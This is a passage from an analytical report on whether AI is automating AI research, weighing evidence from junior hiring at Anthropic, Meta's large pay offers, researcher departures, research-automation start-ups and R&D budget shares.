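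Financial pressure is an obvious alternative explanation for the early part of that fall. Technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic, interest rates then rose, and graduates were the easiest group to stop hiring. Anthropic was growing fast and had little trouble raising money, so it would have felt less of this pressure, which may be why its junior share was still 27% in early 2025. It may have been catching up with an industry that had already cut back on junior hiring.

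#### Studies of the whole economy

Economists have tried to isolate AI's effect by comparing workers who are more and less exposed to it. The best-known attempt is a Stanford study that calls young workers "canaries in the coal mine". According to Observer's *A.I. Is Eroding the ‘Bottom Rungs’ of Career Ladders, Harvard Researchers Warn* (2025), the study's 2025 version found a relative fall of 13% in the employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed fields such as coding and customer service, while opportunities grew for more experienced workers in those fields. In an August 2026 update, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers, but found no widespread displacement of workers.

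The gap has widened as AI has improved, as one would expect if AI were the cause. But the jobs most exposed to AI are also the easiest to do from home. New graduates are hard to train over video calls, so companies that moved to remote work after 2020 had a reason to prefer people who already knew the job. In a comparison of exposed and unexposed occupations, this preference could look like an effect of AI. Remote work is a much less likely explanation for Anthropic. Its junior share fell by two thirds in about eighteen months, long after the pandemic, and there is no sign that it moved its engineers to remote work during that time.

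The Harvard study of junior roles, described in the first section, avoids part of the problem by comparing employers instead of occupations. Observer reports that the study's data covered 62 million workers and that only 3.7% of the companies counted as adopters of AI. Such a small minority is likely to be unusual in other ways. Surprisingly, the sharpest fall in junior hiring was in wholesale and retail trade rather than software. The study links this fall to customer communication and paperwork.

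Anthropic's own economists found a weaker result in a March 2026 study, described in City AM's *Anthropic*. The rate at which 22- to 25-year-olds started jobs in occupations highly exposed to AI fell by about 14% from its 2022 level. They called the drop only marginally statistically significant and found no significant rise in unemployment. Their measure of exposure has the advantage of counting what people do with Claude as well as what a model could do in theory. Anthropic estimates that a model could in theory do 94% of the tasks in computing and mathematical jobs, but actual use covered about a third.

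The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of chatbot use in Denmark to official employment records. They found no difference in earnings or hours between workers who had adopted the tools and similar workers who had not. The Danish records are far better than data built from LinkedIn profiles, and the surveys 		recorded who used AI, so it didn't have to be inferred from job titles. But the study covers only the first two years after ChatGPT, when even enthusiasts used chatbots mostly for drafting and advice. It is good evidence that those early tools were not already eliminating jobs in 2023 and 2024. It doesn't measure how agents affected heavy users in 2026, and it is poorly suited to detecting a fall in hiring because it compares people who already have jobs.

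The interviews in Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), published in November, are closer in time to the company's own decline. Three researchers who had also worked on the October study carried out 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring. Employment changed the same way at Anthropic and in the Harvard study, so the mechanism is at least plausible outside frontier developers. But all 58 companies are Anthropic's customers, so companies that tried Claude and found that it changed nothing would be less likely to appear. Interviewees may also be polite about the tool when speaking to the firm that makes it.

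### How much of the decline is left for AI

The junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell by 18 percentage points, from 27% to about 9%, in about a year and a half. Industry figures give a rough estimate of how far it would have fallen if Anthropic had followed one of two wider trends. On the slower trend, in which new graduates' share of big-tech hires halves every five years, it would have fallen to about 22%. On the faster trend, a fall from three in ten to one in ten within two years, it would have reached about 12%.

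So the general decline in junior hiring could account for between 5 and 15 of the 18 points, leaving between 3 and 13 for causes particular to Anthropic. These ranges are rough because the two trends are for new graduates, while Anthropic's figure is for junior staff, and because nobody knows whether the fast decline of 2023 to 2025 would have continued at the same pace.

The remainder also includes the effects of Anthropic's growing appeal to senior engineers and its shortage of people to train beginners, so it can't all be attributed to AI. Subtracting the faster industry trend may also hide some of AI's effect at Anthropic. That trend includes 2025, when many of the same employers began using coding agents, so AI may have caused part of it.

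The managers' answers make it unlikely that AI had no effect on the decline. Around a third of those in machine learning said they had hired less because of AI, and many others had changed whom they looked for. The unusually steep fall in junior postings after December 2025, just before engineering teams began to discuss needing fewer juniors, also fits AI better than a slow change in the industry. AI probably caused a real part of the decline, and probably more of it in 2026 than in 2025, but the published figures support only a wide range for its share.

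The evidence shows even less about research staff. Anthropic did not publish the share of junior staff among the people who do AI R&D, so its research teams may have almost entirely stopped hiring beginners, or they may have changed less than the product teams. The closest thing to direct evidence comes from the machine-learning managers. Two thirds of them did not report hiring less because of AI, in organisations where agents would soon log 19 hours for every hour that people worked.

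## Meta's pay offers to leading researchers

AI tools could affect researchers' pay before they affect how many researchers companies hire. If the tools make the best researchers far more productive, companies might bid up pay for those few without changing the rest of their hiring. In summer 2025, as AI companies were starting to use coding agents, Meta offered some researchers more than $100 million each to join a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Offers that large might be a sign that AI had made a few people enormously valuable, but there are at least three other explanations that don't require any automation.

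### What Meta offered, and to whom

Altman made the offers public on his brother's podcast in June 2025. According to Quartz's *Sam Altman says Meta is dangling $100 million signing bonuses*, he said Meta had made "giant offers" to many people at OpenAI and that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted. Shibu (2025), in *Meta’s Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is ‘Being Dishonest’*, reports that Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told staff Altman was "being dishonest". But Meta disputed the form of the offers more than their size. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* cites a Wired report that Bosworth told employees Meta had offered some new hires $100 million as total pay, not as a signing bonus.

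Four accounts describe the largest reported packages. Siegler, in *Meta's 'Godfather' Offer*, quotes Wired on the offers to OpenAI staff. Fortune (2025) covers Ruoming Pang, who led Apple's work on foundation models, and IBTimes UK's *AI Whiz Kid Turned Down $125 Million From Meta* covers Matt Deitke, who was working on the startup Vercept. The Wall Street Journal's *Thanks for Your $1 Billion Job Offer, Mark Zuckerberg. I'm Gonna Pass* covers Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab.

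| Offered to | Reported package | Period | Average per year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least ten OpenAI staff | up to $300m each | four years | $75m | number who accepted unknown |
| Ruoming Pang | over $200m | several years | about $50m if four years | joined |
| Matt Deitke | $125m, then up to $250m | four years | $62.5m | refused, then joined |
| Andrew Tulloch | up to $1.5bn | at least six years | up to $250m | refused, joined later on undisclosed terms |

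The smallest of these averages is nearly three times the median pay of S&P chief executives in 2024, which was $17.1 million according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

Most of the reported sums are the maximum a recruit could receive. The Tulloch figure assumed top bonuses and an extraordinary rise in Meta's share price. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the description "inaccurate and ridiculous" and said that any package depended on the shares going up. If Meta promises someone shares worth $100 million today and the price doubles, she will have $200 million, although Meta's opinion of her hasn't changed. A report that uses the second number is therefore partly a forecast of the share price. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* says that the offers also included cash bonuses and compensation for shares that recruits forfeited by leaving their old employer.

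Enough people accepted Meta's offers to worry OpenAI. *Meta taps four OpenAI researchers for Superintelligence team* (Gurman and Wagner, 2025) reported the first four in late June, including Jiahui Yu and Shuchao Bi. By the end of the year, more than 20 OpenAI employees had moved to Meta, including Shengjia Zhao, a co-creator of ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI sets new record for highest employee pay in tech startup history* (Singh, 2025). Andrew Tulloch joined in October 2025, Reuters reported, but The Next Web's *Andrew Tulloch, Meta’s star AI recruit, is leaving* reports that he is leaving within a year of joining.

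The campaign may not have left Meta with more researchers. 宁明亮Seerning (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, cites People in AI data according to which Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785.

### Pay at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI responded within weeks. In August 2025 it gave one-off bonuses, some worth millions of dollars, to some research and engineering staff, and it later told employees it would end the six-month wait before their shares began to vest. Singh relays a Wall Street Journal estimate that OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million for each of about 4,000 employees, more than seven times what Google disclosed in 2003, the year before it went public. OpenAI expected stock pay to equal 46% of its 2025 revenue. That is consistent with the average, since 46% of the $13 billion reported for the year is about $6 billion, or $1.5 million per employee.

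OpenAI's UK arm spent an average of £2.3 million per employee in 2025. Its accounts show £87.4 million in wages and £167.8 million in share awards, according to Világgazdaság's *Brutális összegeket fizet az OpenAI Londonban* (2026). In dollars, the average package rose from about $1.47 million in 2024 to $3.1 million in 2025, while the average number of staff doubled from 55 to 110, according to Infobae's *Cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026).

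This does not show that researchers' pay doubled, because the London office also employs people in sales, marketing and government affairs, and a change in the mix of staff moves the average. The value of the shares also follows OpenAI's valuation, which rose from $500 billion in October 2025 to $852 billion in March 2026, according to Dagens PS's *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var*.

TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* reports that, according to Anthropic's filing, personnel cost the company $1.711 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $489 million a year earlier. Most of the increase came from hiring more people, but the cost per employee also rose 29%, from about $250,000 to $322,000, based on headcount at the end of each quarter.

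The true rise is probably larger. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* explains that Anthropic won't record any expense for its restricted stock units until it lists, so both quarters' figures leave these awards out. Employees' wealth has grown even faster. IBTimes UK gives an average exercise price of $2.89 for outstanding options, which is what the holder pays for a share, and some shareholders sold at $25.91 in April 2026. Staff with old options became rich without new offers because investors wanted Anthropic's shares.

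### Meta cut jobs at the same time

Early in 2025 Meta dismissed about 5% of its staff, whom it described as its lowest performers. In October it cut about 600 jobs from Meta Superintelligence Labs, across its older research group, FAIR, and its AI product and infrastructure teams, but spared the new team that included many of the expensive recruits. Alexandr Wang, who leads the labs, told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. Meta kept recruiting for the new team, which it would have had little reason to do if it had made the cuts because AI was doing the researchers' work.

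The 2026 cuts were far larger. Meta announced in an internal memo of 23 April that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, and close 6,000 open roles. The aim, quoted in The Straits Times' *Meta to cut 10% of workforce in AI push*, was to run the company more efficiently and "offset the other investments we're making". Meta expected to spend $115–135 billion on capital projects that year, up from $72 billion in 2025. When it carried out the layoffs in May, it also moved 7,000 people, mostly to new organisations building AI tools and apps. Engadget's *Meta has reportedly laid off 8,000 employees* quotes a technical writer who said Meta had let their "entire 'function'" go, "traded in for dollars to be spent on AI investment".

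Meta appears to have been moving money from staff to chips, but it also had a plan to replace people with AI. *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) describes Project OT, under which Meta explored cutting some teams by up to 60%. Meta cancelled a second wave of layoffs when its AI agents did worse than it had hoped. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), which draws on internal documents, says that employees also rebelled. Klaric (2026), summarising a Reuters investigation in *The Pulse*, goes further than Stan and says the leadership had decided on the 60% cut before Zuckerberg changed his mind. *Mark Zuckerberg Admits Mistakes During Meta's AI Restructuring* (Ziyauddin, 2026) reports that by June Zuckerberg had admitted mistakes in the restructuring and Meta had ruled out more company-wide layoffs in 2026.

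Project OT is the clearest known case of a frontier developer planning large staff cuts around AI. Meta based the May layoffs partly on a forecast, which was wrong, at least for 2026. An outsider who saw only the layoffs might have wrongly concluded that agents had already taken over the work. The plan also concerned Meta's workforce in general, so it is weak evidence about AI R&D.

### Four explanations of very high pay

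Meta's offers may be so high because very few people have the skills. Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* quotes a Chinese headhunter who says that only about 200 people in China can lead the training of a large model from scratch. There are so few because nobody can learn this without thousands of chips to practise on, and few employers have them. Scarcity explains why a company can't just hire someone else, but not why it pays $50 million a year rather than $2 million, since plenty of rare skills pay badly.

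The second explanation is that companies are racing each other and can hire away each other's staff. 宁明亮Seerning argues that companies base their bids on what they would lose if a rival got the researcher. A new hire knows what her old employer tried and which experiments failed, and Wallstreetcn's article says that companies are paying for these "recipes". Meta had fallen behind on models in 2025 and had plenty of cash, so it had strong reason to bid high.

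The race between AI companies also pushes up Meta's offers because researchers can forfeit shares when they change employers. If a researcher would lose $40 million of OpenAI shares by leaving, Meta has to offer her more than that before she gains anything, even if she would do the same work. If OpenAI's valuation then rises by 70%, Meta has to offer more than $68 million.

Third, a researcher may be worth a lot because she directs costly compute. If C is the yearly cost of that compute and she makes it g% more productive, her value to the company is roughly

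value per year = C × g%

A researcher who makes $1 billion of compute 5% more productive adds $50 million a year, about the yearly value of Pang's package if it runs for four years. She could do this without an AI assistant, by choosing better training data or stopping a doomed experiment early. If she has $2 billion of compute the next year, the same skill is worth $100 million. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a version of this argument when he confirmed that Meta's offers were real and called them cheap compared with the value created.

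A company should pay at most $50 million, and that much only if nobody else could do the job. If the next-best candidate would make the compute 4% more productive, hiring the better one adds only $10 million. The value of compute therefore explains the high offers only if such researchers are also scarce. Meta's spending on compute does explain how it could afford the campaign. Ten packages at the full $300 million would cost $750 million a year, about 0.6% of its planned capital spending for 2026.

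The fourth explanation is that AI tools multiply what the best researchers can do. Only this explanation would make pay a sign of research automation. Anthropic makes a similar claim to investors about its engineers when it cites the 45-fold rise in the code each contributes.

Multiplying everyone's output equally doesn't by itself increase the ratio between the best researchers' output and everyone else's. Suppose one idea in five works for a leading researcher and one in twenty for an ordinary one. If each tests ten ideas a year, the leading researcher averages 2 successes and the ordinary one 0.5. If agents let each test forty, the averages rise to 8 and 2, and the ratio is still four to one. The ratio grows only if the tools help the best researchers more than others, or replace part of what others do. Replacement is quite plausible for research engineers, whose work is mostly implementation.

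### What the pay gap should look like

High pay at the top fits all four explanations, so it can't distinguish them. The pay of everyone else might.

| Explanation | Leading researchers | Ordinary research engineers | Junior staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few people have the skills | high while the skills stay rare | little change | little change |
| Companies race and poach | rises with rivals' bids and valuations | rises if rivals want them too | rises if rivals want them too |
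| Compute is costly | rises with the compute budget | rises, probably more slowly | small rise |
| AI tools multiply the best | rises | flat or falling compared with the top | flat |

The important comparison is between the last two rows. As training runs get bigger, an engineer who stops one from crashing saves more money, so expensive compute should raise her pay too, unless agents can do her work. Research automation of this kind would therefore widen the gap between pay at the top and pay for ordinary research engineers, while junior pay stagnates.

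Rising pay for engineers would count against the fourth explanation but wouldn't refute it, because Gans and Goldfarb's bottleneck result means that partial automation can raise an engineer's pay for a time.

US visa filings list research scientists and research engineers separately. Dagens' *OpenAI salaries revealed* gives base salaries at OpenAI from filings over the four quarters to December 2025. Research scientists earned between $245,000 and $685,000 and research engineers between $210,000 and $460,000, so the top of the scientists' range was about 49% higher. The prediction is that the gap will grow, but there are no matching figures for 2024 to show whether it has. The filings also omit stock pay, which averaged $1.5 million per person at OpenAI, far more than the $225,000 difference between the tops of the two salary ranges.

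The data on Meta's own pay have the same limitation. In July 2025, Fortune put the median base pay of Meta's research scientists at about $400,000, which shares and bonuses could double or triple. A package worth $50 million a year is therefore roughly 40 to 60 times an ordinary Meta scientist's total pay. Nobody has published the same ratio for 2024 or 2026.

The best evidence of change over time comes from China, and it goes against the prediction. According to Wallstreetcn, an ordinary algorithm researcher at a leading Chinese company will now accept no less than 2 million yuan a year, up from 1 million a year earlier. Doctoral interns on core projects at ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day. Two years ago the average doctoral intern earned about 10,000 yuan a month, so at 21 working days a month the increase is more than tenfold. This overstates the rise, because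 it compares interns on the most sought-after projects with an average. Still, junior pay in these teams has clearly not stagnated, even though they also have AI tools.

New money is the most likely reason. Tencent began recruiting aggressively, and several Chinese startups raised large sums or listed their shares, which fits the racing explanation. But competition could also be hiding an effect of automation. If agents had reduced junior pay by a fifth while bidding raised it tenfold, nobody could detect the reduction from the overall rise in pay.

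Ordinary engineers still seem to be in demand in the United States too. Main Street Independent's *Companies pay big bonuses and premiums to win AI-skilled workers* (2026) reports that Serval, an AI startup with 100 engineering jobs to fill, was offering a $30,000 signing bonus and a $10,000 holiday. One startup's offer is weak evidence, and Serval isn't a frontier developer.

The data do not settle whether AI tools have widened the pay gap, but they give some reason to think that the bidding began for other reasons. In April 2024, well before agents could do much research work, Fortune reported that Zuckerberg was personally emailing Google DeepMind researchers and offering them very high pay. OpenAI's bonuses came about two months after Altman complained about Meta's offers. The cost of keeping staff rose in those two months, while AI models' abilities changed little. Racing and costly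 compute are together enough to explain the 2025 campaign, though automation may have added to pay since then.

### Would a company sign a four-year deal for work it expects to automate?

Some people draw the opposite conclusion from Meta's offers. They argue that nobody would sign a multi-year package for work that AI will soon do, so Meta must expect to need human researchers until at least 2029. Like the argument about OpenAI's hiring, this one has some force because the company was staking real money.

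But a four-year package usually isn't a promise to pay for four years, because unvested shares generally lapse when someone leaves or is dismissed. Take a package of $50 million a year for four years, and suppose Meta sees a 30% chance each year that it will no longer need the researcher the year after. Its expected cost is

50 × (1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + 0.7³) ≈ $127 million

which is well below the headline figure of $200 million. Tulloch's case shows how far the two can differ. The reported offer covered at least six years, and he stayed for less than one. According to Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, he had been putting off his departure until Meta launched its Muse models.

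A stronger reply is that a researcher's work may be worth the most in the last years before automation. The researcher above, who makes $1 billion of compute 5% more productive, adds $50 million in the first year. If the compute she directs grows by 70% a year, roughly as Meta's planned capital spending did from 2025 to 2026, she adds $85 million in the second year and about $145 million in the third. The total of about $280 million would exceed a $200 million package, even if AI replaced her at the end of the third year and Meta still had to pay her in full.

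This reply weakens pay as evidence. If a company that expects automation in three years and a company that expects none would both pay $50 million a year, readers can't tell from an offer of that size whether the company making it expects automation.

The terms of the offers could be better evidence than the total. A company that expected to automate the work soon would avoid guaranteeing cash in the third and fourth years, and a researcher who shared that expectation would want her money early. Wired's figures put more than $100 million of the $300 million in the first year, compared with $75 million if Meta had spread it evenly over four years. But a company would also make a large first payment to compensate a researcher for shares forfeited at OpenAI. Meta hasn't published the terms of any of these packages, so outsiders can't tell how much of the later money it was bound to pay.

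## Researchers who leave for other companies

A job offer shows what a company thinks a researcher is worth. Her decision to leave depends on what she thinks of the company and her own prospects, and she may have used models that the public won't see for months. The jobs researchers take next also help explain a fall in headcount. If a company's research staff shrinks by 50, AI may have replaced those people or rivals may have hired them.

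Three rivals hired most of the researchers and advanced engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports an analysis by the British firm Zeki Data, which found that 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. All three companies have capable coding agents of their own but still hired these people.

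### Retention and moves between companies

The most quoted retention figures are older. They measure the share of employees still at a company at the end of their second year, according to Dataconomy's *Is artificial intelligence actually killing all the entry-level tech jobs* (2025). SignalFire's (2025) report on technology workers put retention at Anthropic at 80%. DeepMind's figure was 78% and OpenAI's was 67%, according to Fortune (2025), and Meta's was 64%. If people left at a constant rate, Anthropic lost about 11% of these employees a year and OpenAI about 18%.

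The figures cover all employees, not just researchers. They also can't show any effect of recent AI. The employees joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, so the two years over which their retention was measured ended by early 2025, when agents could do little research. Figures for later hires would make a useful comparison, but SignalFire (2026) published no new retention figures.

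SignalFire also found that engineers' moves between companies favoured Anthropic by eight to one over OpenAI and almost 11 to one over DeepMind, Fortune reports. If those are ratios of the numbers who moved, company size explains part of them. If every engineer is equally likely to switch, a company with three times as many engineers as its rival will lose three times as many to that rival as it gains. SignalFire said that some of the imbalance was to be expected, since Anthropic was the fashionable newcomer and DeepMind had a large team of long-serving staff.

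Zeki's data are newer and focus more closely on research staff. They cover 20,900 people at ten companies and leave out managers, interns and people in customer-facing jobs. However, they include some product engineers, because they count everyone with the title "member of technical staff".

| Company | Period | People joining for each one leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI | 2025 | 5.7 |
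| Meta | 2025 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | second quarter of 2023 | about 12 |
| Google DeepMind | third quarter of 2026 | about 2 |

According to Zeki, research and engineering headcount has grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at DeepMind. Its figures come from public information and may miss people, but they are the closest thing outsiders have to a count of research staff, and they show no sign of a decline.

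Either more departures or slower hiring could explain DeepMind's falling ratio of hires to departures. Suppose 100 researchers leave a company every year. If it hires 1,200 people in a year, the ratio is 12 to one. If it hires 200, the ratio is two to one, even though no more people are leaving. A company that hired fewer researchers because AI did the work of new recruits would show the same fall.

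The current and former DeepMind staff who spoke to Nolan gave other reasons for the departures, including rivals' cash offers, poor morale, frustration at Google's position in the AI race, and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. DeepMind had also begun holding back some papers for six months, which matters to scientists who want to publish.

Nolan reports that DeepMind had a net loss of specialists in language models and multimodal systems, citing their 19.2% share of leavers and 15.6% share of joiners. But those shares imply a net loss only if fewer than about 1.2 people joined for each one who left. If two people joined for each one who left, DeepMind hired about 31 specialists for every 19 it lost.

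### Moves that outsiders miss or see late

SignalFire left Meta's AI group out of its 2026 figures for frontier developers because LinkedIn doesn't list it separately from the rest of Meta. Other moves are missing or appear late because the people involved can't announce them.

Some researchers have non-compete clauses, which bar them from working for a rival for a set period after they leave. FutureSearch, a forecasting site, puts these periods at 6 to 12 months. A researcher who resigns in January may not appear at her new company until the following January, long after the events that led her to leave. If her old employer pays her during that time, known as garden leave, it may still include her in its headcount although she is doing no research. If a tenth of researchers leave each year and all of them take 12 months of garden leave, those on leave make up about 9% of the research payroll.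 California generally doesn't enforce non-competes, so they should distort the figures more for DeepMind's London staff than for OpenAI or Anthropic.

Confidentiality can completely hide a researcher's move to another company. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2024. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer's Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b* relays a Wall Street Journal report that SSI discouraged its staff, then about 20 people, from mentioning it on LinkedIn. If someone left OpenAI for SSI and didn't update her LinkedIn profile, a dataset based on those profiles would still list her as an OpenAI employee.

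Purchases of whole teams cause a different error. Suppose 40 researchers leave OpenAI to found a start-up, and OpenAI buys the start-up two years later to get them back. The data will show 40 departures and then 40 arrivals, as though OpenAI had beaten its rivals to 40 recruits. If the researchers still list the start-up as their employer on their profiles, the data will show only the departures.

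### Start-ups that aim to automate research

Several well-known researchers have left large companies to automate AI research. Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, and three colleagues announced Discovery Loop in August 2026. According to Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026), they want to automate the cycle of proposing a hypothesis, running the experiment, judging the result and learning from it. They are starting with machine learning and will use the system on their own work before offering it to others.

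Recursive Superintelligence is a similar company, founded by former leaders from Meta, DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere. The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026) reports that the company had no product when it announced its funding in May. Jerry Tworek left OpenAI in January 2026 and founded Core Automation, which he wants to make "the most automated AI lab in the world", according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. He imagines small teams using agents to do work that used to take entire organisations.

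These companies have very few staff for the money they raise, which could mean they need fewer researchers because AI does the research. The table includes SSI, although automating research is not its stated aim.

| Company | Date | Staff | Funding round | Funding per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | 2025 | about 20 | $2bn | $100m |
| Recursive Superintelligence | May 2026 | 25 to 30 | $650m | at least $22m |
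| Discovery Loop | December 2026 | 43 | $1.2bn | $28m |

SSI was the smallest and had the most money per person, so automation isn't needed to explain a tiny, rich research company. BusinessLIVE's *Nvidia and Jane Street back Mira Murati's AI start-up* (2025) reports that Thinking Machines Lab, another start-up founded by OpenAI alumni, raised about $2 billion within months of its launch, with no product or revenue. Investors were evidently willing to pay for the founders' reputations.

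Much of the money goes on chips. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, reports that SSI planned to increase its compute tenfold within 12 months. A company that spends far more on compute than on people has a low labour share from the start, even if AI hasn't taken over anyone's work.

These companies are new, which explains most of the rest. Discovery Loop reached 43 people in four months, after more than 400 in-person interviews, and is still hiring. Two former DeepMind researchers founded Reflection AI in 2024, and it has grown to about 320 staff by FutureSearch's count. Autoscience is smaller, and its chief executive says its researchers "are AI systems", but even it planned to spend part of its $14 million on more engineers (Autoscience, 2026).

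Dean offers more direct evidence. He claims that each member of his team is at least ten times as productive as people at other organisations he knows, by "several metrics" that he doesn't specify. Some of that may come from agents, but he chose the team from thousands of applicants, and three of the 43 have won the ACM Prize in Computing, a major award. The team also works without a large company's meetings and old code. To isolate the effect of AI, he would have to compare the same people with and without agents.

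Discovery Loop also says it has run more than 5,000 automatic improvement cycles, in which agents work on its models and infrastructure. That is about one a day for each of its current staff. The total doesn't show how many cycles produced an improvement worth keeping.

The size of these companies will become better evidence of automated research as they age. If Discovery Loop still has about 50 people in 2028 and has trained a model that competes with those of companies employing thousands, its age will no longer explain its small staff. Outsiders would still need to check how much it had borrowed from published research and other companies' models.

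### Resigning with a warning

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that his post accusing both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" drew more than 100 million views. According to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, he had been at Anthropic for four months, and his shares would have begun to vest after six.

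People who own shares in an AI company have a reason to exaggerate how powerful AI is about to become, since investors may pay more for a company that seems close to a breakthrough. Coxon gave up shares at Anthropic and so no longer has that reason. An insincere person would give up shares only if they valued the attention more, so the more valuable the shares, the more likely it is that someone who gives them up is sincere.

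How much Coxon gave up is not public, and it may be less than it sounds. By resigning when he did instead of two months later, he lost only what would have vested in those two months. Someone who fears a catastrophe within a few years may also care less about money due later. He also kept his shares in OpenAI, though attacking the company may have reduced their value.

The sacrifice is good evidence that Coxon believes his warning, but he could still be wrong. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, and that he was worried about what competitive pressure would lead to. His warning is about systems he expects companies to build, so it doesn't measure how much research AI already does.

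Coxon is a better witness to what his colleagues think. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger's agreement is notable because he still works there. But two people's statements don't show how widely Anthropic's staff share the belief.

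One resignation with a public warning is also weak evidence, because a large company is likely to have one anyway. Suppose each of 3,000 technical staff, roughly Anthropic's number, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of resigning this way in a given year. The chance of at least one such resignation is then 95%. If rapid automation doubled each person's chance, the chance of at least one would rise only to 99.8%. A run of such resignations would be much stronger evidence, provided the people who left had reached their views independently.

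### Why staying and leaving can both look like confirmation

Hubinger and Coxon apparently agree about the danger, but one stayed and the other left. Coxon's explanation, in a translation of his post in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, is that people at Anthropic understand the risks but don't expect anyone else to act responsibly, so they think they have to build the technology themselves.

The same problem arises with ordinary career moves. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that some researchers think they have less and less time to earn a premium for their skills, because AI may eventually do more of their work. A researcher who thinks so might leave for a better offer while she can still get one, but she might equally stay, because automated research will need her employer's compute and could make the company's shares far more valuable.

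| | Stays | Leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Expects rapid automation | wants the compute and the shares, or hopes to make AI safer | wants to sell her skills while they are scarce, or fears the result |
| Expects slow progress | likes the work, or has shares still to vest | has a better offer, or thinks the company's approach has stalled |

Someone who already believes in rapid automation can use the top row to explain any move, and a sceptic can use the bottom row. Tworek left OpenAI to automate research. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, left the company in July 2026 and was reportedly returning to OpenAI to work on AI that improves itself. Both moves can seem to confirm that automation is near, although they went in opposite directions.

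A departure is evidence of automation only if it is more likely when automation is near than when it is far off. Suppose 15% of researchers leave in a normal year. If the prospect of automation persuades another 5% of researchers to leave while they can, and persuades 5% who would have left to stay for their shares, the departure rate is still 15%, even though a tenth of researchers have changed their plans.

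An observer has to make a prediction that could fail, or they can explain any result after the fact. The prediction should name the group, the direction, the size of the change and the date. For example, if research engineers and similarly experienced research scientists at DeepMind left AI R&D altogether at about the same rate in 2025, someone might predict that the engineers will leave at twice the scientists' rate by the end of 2027, because AI automates implementation first. The prediction would fail if the two rates stayed within a fifth of each other. Moves to rival AI companies wouldn't count, because bidding for staff can cause them without any automation.

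DeepMind suits this test because it uses separate titles for scientists and engineers. Anthropic would be a poor choice because it doesn't. Also, once its shares are listed and employees can sell them, many will be able to afford to quit, whatever they think AI will do to their jobs.

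## Research budgets and what companies could report

Job postings, pay and departures describe the people who do AI research, but research also needs compute. An AI agent that takes over an engineer's work isn't on the payroll, but the company has to pay for the chips it runs on. If AI does more of the research, compute should take up a growing share of the research budget, and a company's accounts might show this even if its headcount doesn't.

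Chan and colleagues propose tracking this as the capital share of AI R&D spending:

capital share = compute costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending × 100

Total research spending covers pay, compute and all other research costs. When the other costs are small, the capital share is roughly 100% minus the labour share. The capital share helps determine whether automation adds or removes research staff.

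Growth alone doesn't change the capital share, because a company that doubles both its staff and its compute has the same share as before. The share can also show automation that isn't visible in headcount. In the earlier example of a company that at first spent four times as much on people as on compute, the number of research staff rose by more than half and then fell below its starting level, while the capital share rose at every step, from 20% to 83%.

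Chan and colleagues consider the figure easy to produce, since companies already track R&D spending for budgets and tax. Toner and colleagues list the distribution of R&D spending as an indicator but, as with employment patterns, don't mark it as especially valuable or easy to collect. They also suggest a more specific version, which compares the compute allocated to experiments designed mainly by people with the compute allocated to those designed mainly by AI. That would show how far managers trust agents to decide what is worth trying.

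### Why the share can rise without automation

The capital share also rises when training runs get bigger, when chips get more expensive or when a company wastes compute. Chan and colleagues acknowledge all of these problems. The table shows three ways a hypothetical company with a starting research budget of 100 could reach a capital share of 70%.

| | Staff | Training and experiments | Research agents | Capital share | Agents' share of compute |
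|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 55 | 5 | 60% | 8% |
| Agents replace a quarter of the staff | 30 | 55 | 15 | 70% | 21% |
| Chips cost 56% more | 40 | 86 | 8 | 70% | 8% |
| Training runs grow | 40 | 88 | 5 | 70% | 5% |

Only the second row involves automation, and the capital share can't distinguish it from the other two rows. The last column can, but filling it in requires the company to disclose what it uses its compute for.

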